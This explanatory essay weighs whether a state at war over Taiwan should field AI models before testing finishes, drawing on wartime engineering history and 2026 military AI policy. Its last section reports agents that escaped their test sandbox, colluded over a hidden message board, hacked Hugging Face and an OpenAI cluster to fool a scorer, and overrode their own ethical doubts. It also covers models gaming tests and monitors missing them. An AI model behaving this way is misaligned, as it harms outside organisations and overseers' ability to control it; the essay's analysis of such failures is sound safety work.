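# Whether accepting higher AI accident risk to win a war is rational

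## The question and the terms it needs

States at war accept risks that they refuse in peacetime, because they think defeat would be worse than the accidents. They fly aircraft that have not finished their trials and issue weapons that sometimes kill their own crews. Whether the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence is a newer question. The most capable AI systems might one day escape human control, and such an accident could harm the winner of the war as well as the loser and neutral countries.

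Suppose the United States is at war with China to defend Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. Some weeks into the war, an American developer finishes a model that is clearly better than anything in service at planning operations and breaking into computer networks. The developer's testers ask for six more weeks, but naval planners expect the battle for the island to end sooner. The government can field the model now or wait for the tests. It can also compromise, for instance by letting the model route supply convoys while testing continues on its use in combat, though every such compromise involves the same choice on a smaller scale. Chinese leaders, with models of their own, would face a similar decision.

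### What the extra weeks are for

Testers try to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They measure how often it fails at ordinary work and how it copes with conditions unlike those of its training. They also set up situations in which the model could deceive its operators, switch off its monitoring or resist correction, and see whether it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from general system evaluations. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework for the government to test what frontier models can do in cyberattack and defense, with the developers' consent.

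Six more weeks of testing would give the government better information and a chance to fix what the testers find, but would not make the model safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers can therefore miss dangerous abilities, which makes it hard to know how much better the information would be. A government that waits gives up a fairly certain amount of time for an uncertain gain in safety. The *safety–speed trade-off* is the amount of capability or time given up for each reduction in accident risk.

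### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" excludes software that does one job, such as a missile's guidance system. Newer systems keep replacing the most capable ones, so a military that insists on using frontier AI will always be using the models that testers have had the least time to study.

*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a mild case, a programming assistant deletes the tests its code keeps failing and reports success. In a severe case, a system secretly works against the people who run it.

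*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their interests. A drone that attacks the wrong ship and then obeys the order to return has caused a disaster, but its operators still control it. Other definitions differ over how bad the outcome must be and how quickly it must arrive, and some treat loss of control as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades it by levels. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, harm occurs at scale and few options for containment remain. The institute expects loss of control to come on gradually in most cases, which would make it hard for a wartime staff to say when a troublesome system had become uncontrollable.

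An *accident* is harm caused by an AI system that nobody on the side using the system intended. The term excludes deliberate misuse and the damage a weapon does to the enemy when it works as planned. Accidents can happen without misalignment, for example when bad sensor data leads an aligned system to target a hospital. Misalignment also does not always cause an accident, because operators may catch it in time.

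### What governments have already decided

By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some can find security flaws and chain them into an attack on their own. Militaries use such systems in combat. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

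American officials have also put a view of the trade-off in writing. The central text is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders dated January 9. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to work from the premise that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins," in a passage that describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future.

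Several orders put the sentence into practice. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers," he listed test and evaluation among the things that can obstruct rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war," and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

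One difference from the Taiwan case is that the 30-day clock starts when a company releases a model to the public. By then the company has normally run its own safety tests, so the rule shortens the time for the military's additional checks. In a war over Taiwan, the government might want a model before its developer had finished testing it.

The Navy followed in July, when Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed a Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced that it took effect immediately. The strategy repeats Hegseth's comparison of risks word for word, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, and places it within a "Wartime Approach," according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It includes plans for language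 models and AI agents aboard warships that can work when an enemy has cut communications.

Two of the Navy's measures affect who would make the choice and when. One moves decisions about risk "to the lowest level," so an officer responsible for a single program could make the judgment. The other creates an AI War Council, which Cao wants in place by the end of December 2026. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reported that one of the council's tasks is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on deploying AI. Officials may therefore settle part of the Taiwan question in peacetime, before anyone knows what the war or the model looks like.

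Hegseth's memorandum refers to adversaries without naming China. But when the Navy was drafting its strategy, its chief data and AI officer, Stuart Wagner, presented the work as preparation for a potential war with China, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). China's military is also seeking AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defense and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of its procurement requests, described by The Decoder.

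### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Much depends on what Hegseth meant by "imperfect alignment", which he did not define. It could describe a tool that sometimes misreads an instruction or drafts a poor summary, and few people would delay a useful system over such harmless faults, even in peacetime. It could also describe a system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can stop. All AI systems are imperfectly aligned to some degree, so the phrase covers both, and a reader can agree with Hegseth's sentence about the first while thinking it reckless about the second.

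Hegseth may not even have meant the aims of AI systems. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" in its ordinary office sense, as when he describes his orders as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan," a White House policy document. In that sense, the famous sentence would be a complaint about waiting until every office agrees. The Decoder takes it to be about the AI systems themselves, which seems more natural in a document about fielding new models. The orders on testing are the same on either reading.

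The memorandum also contains no probabilities. Hegseth did not estimate how likely an accident is, how bad it might be, or how much a month's delay would reduce the chance of winning a war. He did not say how much imperfection would be too much. Comparing the two risks overall does not settle a particular decision. Suppose six weeks of testing would cut the chance of a grave accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The government would have to decide whether that reduction is worth a six-week delay. It could reasonably decide that it is for one model but not for another, while still believing that slowness is generally the greater danger.

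A later presidential order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), separates problems that "imperfect alignment" lumps together. President Trump signed it on June 5, telling the military and intelligence agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and also requiring that the AI they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." By the order's definitions, an unreliable system fails to perform as required under given conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, so a misaligned model is one its makers have failed to steer. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and its complete failure would be loss of control.

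The United States therefore has both a policy of speed and a policy of assurance, and how they combine depends on whether anyone can do the testing quickly. Kane and Chaudhry doubt it, because the June memorandum named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. Trump did order the National Security Agency's director and the intelligence chief, among others, to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. That answers part of the complaint, but the methods still need people to apply them. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which describes findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

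### Three separate questions

Debates about statements like Hegseth's tend to treat three questions as one: whether a state would be wise to take the risk, whether it would be entitled to take it, and whether it will take it.

Here, "wise" means in the state's own interests. Fielding the model early is wise if it gives the state better prospects than waiting, given what its government values and has reason to believe. This is what people usually mean when they call a wartime gamble rational. The answer depends on the chance of victory with and without the model, the chance of an accident, and how bad defeat and the accident would each be. It also depends on whose interests count as the state's. A government that expects to fall if it loses Taiwan may rate defeat as far worse than its citizens would.

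A gamble can serve a state's interests and still be morally impermissible. Moral permissibility concerns what the state owes to its own people and to foreigners its gamble could harm, whatever the odds of winning. Sailors on a ship with an untested system have at least joined a navy, and their government answers to their fellow citizens. People in Brazil or Kenya have no vote in Washington or Beijing and would gain little from either side's victory. If an accident could reach them, a calculation that includes only American or Chinese interests leaves out some of the people at risk.

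Predicting what leaders will do requires different evidence, namely orders, institutions, incentives and past conduct. Leaders may take a risk that is bad for their country, or refuse one that would be good for it. The memoranda of 2026 are some evidence of what American leaders would do in a war over Taiwan, since they show what officials are willing to sign in advance. They are weaker evidence of how fast the bureaucracy would act. Hegseth ordered first demonstrations of the department's priority AI projects within six months, but by Kane and Chaudhry's account the department missed that deadline.

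## The ordinary wartime argument for taking extra risk

A navy that sends a ship to sea before finishing its trials is accepting a higher chance of an accident for a better chance of winning. The reasoning has five premises:

1. Defeat would be very bad.
2. Taking the risk buys a real gain in the chance of winning.
3. The accident, if it comes, does less harm than defeat would.
4. The harm falls mainly on the side that chose the risk.
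5. People on that side can see their mistakes and correct them.

An accident that fits this description causes a *confined loss*, meaning harm that falls on the side using the system or on one area of fighting and leaves the winner able to enjoy victory. For example, a gun might burst and kill its crew, or a planning system might send a squadron to the wrong place.

### The rule for confined losses

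The premises lead to a short rule based on *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Defeat has a value of 0 and victory a value of 1. The gain in the chance of winning is *g*, the added probability of an accident is *a*, and the harm the accident would do, measured on the same scale, is *H*. If *H* is 0.05, the government would dislike the accident as much as a fall of five percentage points in its chance of winning.

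Taking the risk adds g to the state's expected value and subtracts a × H. Everything else is the same whether the state takes the risk or not, so it should accept the risk when

g > a × H

Suppose that fielding a weapon early raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and that an accident would be 5 percent as bad as losing the war (H = 0.05). Even if the accident is certain, the state gives up 0.05 to gain 0.10, so it should field the weapon however likely the accident is. The probability matters only when H is larger than the gain. If the accident would be half as bad as losing the war, the same gain justifies raising the probability of an accident by up to 20 percentage points.

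Each premise affects one of these quantities. The worse defeat would be, the larger the unit. The deaths of 500 sailors might be a large part of the gap between winning and losing a quarrel over fishing grounds, but a very small part of it in a war for national survival. The premise that an accident does less harm than defeat keeps H below 1, so any risk is worth taking if it raises the chance of winning by at least as much as it raises the chance of an accident.

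The premise about who bears the harm matters because H counts only the state's own losses. If the accident also hurts people elsewhere, the state can follow the rule correctly and still leave out most of the victims. Correction matters because an unfixed fault causes harm repeatedly. A fault that does 0.01 of harm each time is trivial next to a gain of 0.10, but after 20 repetitions the harm totals 0.20, twice the gain.

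Some accidents cause a state to lose battles, which lowers its chance of winning the war. That effect belongs in g, while H covers the deaths and damage the state would regret even if it won. A planner who estimates g by assuming the weapon works will make every gamble look better than it is.

### Liberty ships

In 1941 the United States began mass-producing a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, to carry supplies through waters where German submarines were sinking merchant ships. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Builders welded the hulls instead of riveting them, as was the older practice, and assembled large sections away from the slipway. The average time on the slipway fell by 80 percent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*. One yard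 launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, though it did so for propaganda.

An official Board of Investigation examined 4,694 welded merchant ships, including Liberties, tankers and other types, and found fractures in 970 of them, or about one in five, according to the welding research organization TWI. Only 127 had fractures of the most serious class, according to a case study from UNC Charlotte. Twenty-five hulls fractured completely. The lecture notes *Liberty ships and welded merchant vessel failures (WWII)*, which draw on the board's report, give a toll of eight ships lost or broken and 26 people killed.

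Haste was part of the cause. In a 1997 draft of the same study, Thompson found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, so did the chance of fractures that threatened a ship's crew. In the published version (2001), Thompson concluded that the yards achieved part of their productivity growth by lowering quality. But the board blamed poor workmanship alone for only 25 percent of the 2,504 fractures it studied, and poor workmanship combined with poor design for another 20 percent. It traced the remaining 55 percent to designs so bad that perfect workmanship would have done little to help. Slower, more careful building would therefore have prevented fewer than half of the fractures.

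More testing might not have caught the rest either, because engineers did not yet know what to test for. The tanker *Schenectady* broke when the air temperature was 23 degrees Fahrenheit. Its steel had been good enough for riveted ships, but few people at the time understood how brittle such steel could become in the cold, or how a welded hull made of it would then behave.

The gamble still looks like a good one. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* calls the overall record "impressively safe," and although the page defends one of the builders, the figures support it. Fractures destroyed or broke about one ship in 590. If slower methods had cut output by 1 percent, the Allies would have had 47 fewer ships. Repairs also kept hundreds of other ships from sailing for a time, but the lost time would have had to be very large to cancel out that advantage.

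The case fits the other premises too. The harm fell on Allied crews and cargoes. A crack in a hull is easy to notice, and engineers could strengthen ships already in service. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship fitted with devices to stop cracks from spreading ever failed.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the war with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. It was meant to pass beneath a ship and explode when a magnetic device sensed the hull. It also had a contact exploder for direct hits.

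Captains soon reported that torpedoes ran under their targets without exploding, went off early, or hit the hull and did nothing. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, tended to blame the crews' aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, had several torpedoes fired through a fishing net. The holes showed they were running about ten feet too deep. Correcting the depth made it easier to see that the magnetic device was unreliable, and a year later Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off. Captains then depended on the contact exploder, and found that it often failed when a torpedo hit squarely, the shot they had trained to make. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plate until they found the weak part. Submarines did not have a dependable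 torpedo until the fall of 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor.

The Navy skipped the tests in peacetime, when it had years to spare, largely to save money rather than to win a war. The torpedo is still the better warning for anyone thinking of skipping tests in wartime, because two of the premises fail in this case. Skipping the tests did not raise the chance of winning, since a submarine that attacks with a dud gives away its position and sinks nothing. And although the mistakes were correctable, people were slow to see them. A captain who hears no explosion cannot easily tell a faulty torpedo from a miss. Each fault also hid another, so fixing one did not make the weapon work. The tests that identified the faults were simple, and quick compared with the months of failed attacks.

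A new AI model's failures could be obvious or hard to detect. If it crashes, or routes a convoy across dry land, its users will notice at once, as sailors noticed cracked hulls. If it ranks targets badly or misjudges where the enemy's ships will be, the result looks like bad luck or bad intelligence, and its users might go on trusting it for some time.

### How much use the tests would cost

The value of getting a cargo ship early is easy to see, because it can start carrying cargo sooner. The value of fielding an AI model early is less obvious, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum gives no estimate of it. That value depends on how much longer the war will last, how long the military needs to put a model into service, and how likely an untested model is to fail its users.

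In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out five principles for laws on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait. A developer could still hand the model to the Navy on the first day, but the proposal shows how long a pause the head of a leading developer thinks reasonable in peacetime. The shortest wait he suggested is somewhat longer than the six weeks that the testers want in the Taiwan case.

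Suppose the Navy needs 30 days to put a model into service, which is the Pentagon's target, and starts only when testing ends. The table shows how many days the Navy would be able to use the model before the war ended.

| War lasts another | No further tests | 60 days of tests | 90 days of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 days | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 180 days | 150 | 90 | 60 |
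| 365 days | 335 | 275 | 245 |

The benefit of skipping the tests depends on how long the war lasts, which nobody will know in the third week. In a very short war, skipping them gains nothing because the model would arrive too late anyway. In a year-long war, testing takes up 18 to 27 percent of the model's useful life. Testing does the most harm in wars of two to four months, where it can keep the model out of the fighting altogether.

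The Navy could reduce the loss by installing the model and training crews during testing. A 60-day test would then delay use by only 30 days. If installation and training took three months, the test would cause no delay. Kane and Chaudhry give some reason to expect slow fielding. They argue that the outcome of military competition depends on how broadly a force adopts a technology, and that the Pentagon lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure to spread AI beyond a few enthusiastic offices.

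### When the untested model fails its own side

The table counts a day with an untested model as equal to a day with a tested one. Suppose instead that a working model would add 10 percentage points to the chance of winning if the Navy had it for the rest of the war, and that a model with a serious hidden fault would subtract 10. If an untested model has an 80 percent chance of working, the expected gain is 8 points minus 2, or 6 points. If testing and repair raise that chance to 95 percent, the expected gain over the same period is 9 points.

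The tested model arrives later, however, and has less time to help. If its effect is proportional to the days it is used, waiting is better whenever the tests leave more than two-thirds of those days. In the year-long war, a 90-day test leaves 73 percent of them, so waiting improves the Navy's chance of winning, even before it considers accidents. In the 180-day war, a 60-day test leaves only 60 percent, so the Navy does better by going ahead without waiting for the test.

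These figures are invented, and the answer changes with them. If the untested model has a 90 percent chance of working, the Navy should wait only if the tests leave at least 89 percent of the war's days, which would rule out even the 60-day test in the year-long war. The most important estimate is therefore how often a new model fails when soldiers and sailors use it, and there is little published evidence on this. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the error rates of current models. It is better evidence that reliability can vary widely between models and between tasks, so a model's good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

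Kane and Chaudhry also describe how a model can fail without making any error, because operators learn not to trust a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified and work around it in the field. The state would then have accepted the extra risk for a model its own forces don't use. Conversely, they worry that operators may defer to a model when they should not, because its recommendations are fluent and include exact coordinates. Testing helps with both problems because operators can learn from it when to rely on the model.

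An enemy could also make the model fail. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that lowering safety standards to keep up with China may itself put the American military at a disadvantage, because adversaries could exploit the weaknesses that quick adoption leaves in place. They don't measure the failure rate, but their argument suggests it would be higher in war than on a test range, where nobody is trying to break the model.

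### Why delay could be decisive

Supporters of speed can accept all of this and still argue that the example undervalues time. It spreads the model's benefit evenly over the war, but in real wars some weeks matter far more than others. If the new model can find a way into the networks that direct Chinese landing ships, its value may lie almost entirely in the days before the landing. A model that arrives a month later, however well tested, would help the United States retake an island that it might have held with the earlier model.

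They can also point to the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the fall of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At that rate, models improve as much in 60 to 90 days as they did before in four to six months, so a navy that always waited that long would always be fighting with models about twice as far behind the best available as the same wait would have left it before.

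The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). At 1.4, the same wait forgoes about three to four months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

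The acceleration may also continue. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Model improvement depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work, so AI would have to speed up that work by much more than two times to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough guess of about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that better models could speed up the work further and produce better models sooner still. If something similar happened in a war, with AI repairing software and designing countermeasures, a side that started two months late might fall further behind each week.

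Many defense analysts already think this way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes the premise of American policy as "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins," and broadly supports it. On this view, the Pentagon has usually had enough inventions but has been slow to adopt them, while China has a system designed to move commercial technology into its forces. Fielding a model early would also test it, since people learn things about it in real operations that they can't learn on a test range.

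### Why it might not be

METR measured how quickly one company improves its models, not how quickly a navy becomes stronger. It cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and may not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. Planning an operation against an enemy who is hiding and lying is messy work. The Navy would also keep the older model during the tests, so the delay would deprive it only of the new model's advantage over the older one.

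The compounding argument is weaker still for this particular delay, because testing a model for combat does not stop its developer from using it in research. Lifland estimates that if developers had to keep every improved model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days, the full automation of such research would arrive about two months later. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, while other research went on. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both forecasts are very uncertain, but they differ because a delay compounds when it takes a tool away from the people who build the next one. Keeping a model off warships for six weeks would not take it away from them. Military engineers who needed the model to repair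 software could also use it during the tests, if they worked on networks cut off from weapons.

Whether six weeks is long also depends on the size of the lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called his company's postponement "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most. But in a war over Taiwan, the rival that matters is China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer to worries about China: the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown that he believes safety requires. They can both be right, since a lead of some months would cover six weeks of tests but not several years of slowdown. However, if China fields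 its models faster than the United States does, American forces could face a newer system than their own even though American companies have the better one.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's recommendations lean toward keeping some of the tests. It wants every waiver of a testing rule to come with continuous evaluation, so that hidden problems do not bring a program down "at the moment they matter most." It also wants the Pentagon to track how quickly units can return to an earlier version, an ability that would have helped submarine crews considerably in 1942.

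Skipping the tests would help most if the new model were much better than the one in service at a task that could decide the battle, the crews were ready to use it, and the fighting would reach its critical point before the tests could finish. The Taiwan case might meet all these conditions. Many other wartime decisions about AI would not, but a general policy of speed would apply to them too.

If the loss would be confined, though, even a small gain in the chance of winning justifies the risk. Suppose again that six weeks of testing would cut the chance of a grave accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If H is 0.05, fielding the model early is worthwhile if it adds more than a twentieth of a percentage point to the chance of winning. Even if the accident were as bad as defeat, a gain of just over one point would be enough. The government would need only good reason to think that the model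 will help its own side more than it hurts it, not a precise estimate of the gain. The wartime argument is therefore strong wherever H is small, but for a system that people might be unable to stop, a small H is the premise most in doubt.

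## Which AI accidents stay on the battlefield and which reach everyone

H is small when the harm cannot spread. A model that routes supply convoys can lose ships, but its mistakes do no damage in a neutral country such as Brazil. A model that nobody could stop might damage computer networks there and everywhere else. Such harm is a *shared loss*: it falls on both belligerents (the states fighting the war) and on neutral states, whoever caused it.

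A shared loss is not necessarily a disaster. If an AI fault knocked out satellite navigation worldwide for two days, every country would suffer, but engineers would restore the service. A pilot's death is permanent but confined. It is therefore useful to consider separately whether a loss is shared, whether people can reverse it, and whether it has an upper limit. That limit usually depends on what the system can reach. A missile battery, for example, can't shoot down more aircraft than it has missiles. Self-copying software has no such built-in limit, and neither does an error that provokes other people to shoot.

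A *catastrophe* is a shared loss so large and lasting that victory is worth nothing afterwards, such as extinction or permanent loss of control. The table sorts AI accidents by whom they would harm.

| Accident | Who bears the loss | Can people reverse it? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hurts its user's own forces | The side using it | Not the deaths, but usually the fault | The forces and weapons it can affect |
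| It causes the deaths of civilians near the fighting | People in one area | Not the deaths, but usually the fault | The number and size of the strikes |
| It widens the war | The belligerents, any state drawn in, and possibly everyone | Often, if someone notices before the shooting starts | How other governments respond |
| People lose control of it | Possibly everyone | Not while the loss of control lasts | Unknown |

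### Harm to one's own side and to civilians nearby

Automated weapons killed friendly forces long before frontier AI existed. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had seconds to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. People were slow to discover the fault, as they had been with the Mark 14 torpedo's faults, but it could harm only aircraft within range of a battery.

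Errors that kill civilians can be much larger. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and was probably due to outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that military systems did not share data with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

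This may not have been an AI accident. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. If planners working from a paper list would have hit the same building, AI made no difference to that strike. AI may still have made such mistakes more likely by increasing the number of targets. With about 1,000 targets on the first day, the military had little time to check each one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

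AI therefore raises the upper limit on this type of loss, but a limit remains. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, a system Israel used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time, and that the people approving its choices often acted as a "rubber stamp." At that rate, 1,000 targets would include 100 mistakes. The loss is terrible, but it is confined to where the bombs fall, and people can fix the cause. After Minab, for example, Palantir changed its Maven system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

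### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

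*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made it look like ordinary analysis. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. The operation stopped when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

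The story relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war," which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired. So intelligence about Chinese cargo was sometimes wrong before chatbots existed, and two governments that want to avoid a war can resolve such an error without fighting. In 1993, though, China agreed to the search. Armed Americans boarding without permission, during another war, would have been more likely to end up in a fight.

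The chatbot did not control any weapon, and people made every decision that followed, so many proposals for safe military AI would not have prevented the incident. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the reports that people read before they decide. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems could give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computerized warning of American missiles. Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer, but an officer reading a polished report may not know that a computer produced it.

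In a war over Taiwan, the United States and China would already be fighting, so the danger would be an AI error that brings in another country or leads to the use of nuclear weapons. A model might wrongly identify a neutral tanker as carrying Chinese missiles, or misclassify the movement of conventional missiles as preparations for a nuclear attack. The second error is easy to make because some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead. The harm would depend on how frightened governments respond, so nobody can work out its upper limit by inspecting the model. Such an accident could end in nuclear war even if people never lost control of the AI.

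However, an error like this is comparatively simple to remedy, because it does damage through people who believe it, and those people can check it first. The officials who stopped the boarding had a few hours and access to the evidence. More testing of the chatbot might have helped, but so would a rule that a second analyst must read the sources before anyone acts on an AI-written report. According to CNN, the military had no single standard for verifying such information.

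### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about loss of control comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

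The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. A flaw in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. The agents soon found a general way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the effort gained them nothing.

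Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but went ahead anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO," which it treated as permission.

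OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. After an outage on July 4, the security team closed one route and later rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The people leading that response did not know what the board was. By July 8, agents in new test runs had built another. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

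OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot." It shows that current models can escape an enclosure that skilled engineers thought secure, work together and break into another organization, all without anyone telling them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incident to two indicators of loss-of-control risk: acquiring resources without authorization, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues a goal from training in a situation where its makers never intended it to.

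By the definition used here, though, OpenAI did not lose control, because it could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. For eleven days, nobody who could have stopped them understood that they needed to. This was a failure of detection, which existing methods can fix. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In later trials, adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

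There is also little sign that the agents wanted power or survival for its own sake. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs because the results would help the group. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), published under the same title, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves is not entirely reassuring, because it means that switching off one agent may not stop a project it shares with hundreds of others.

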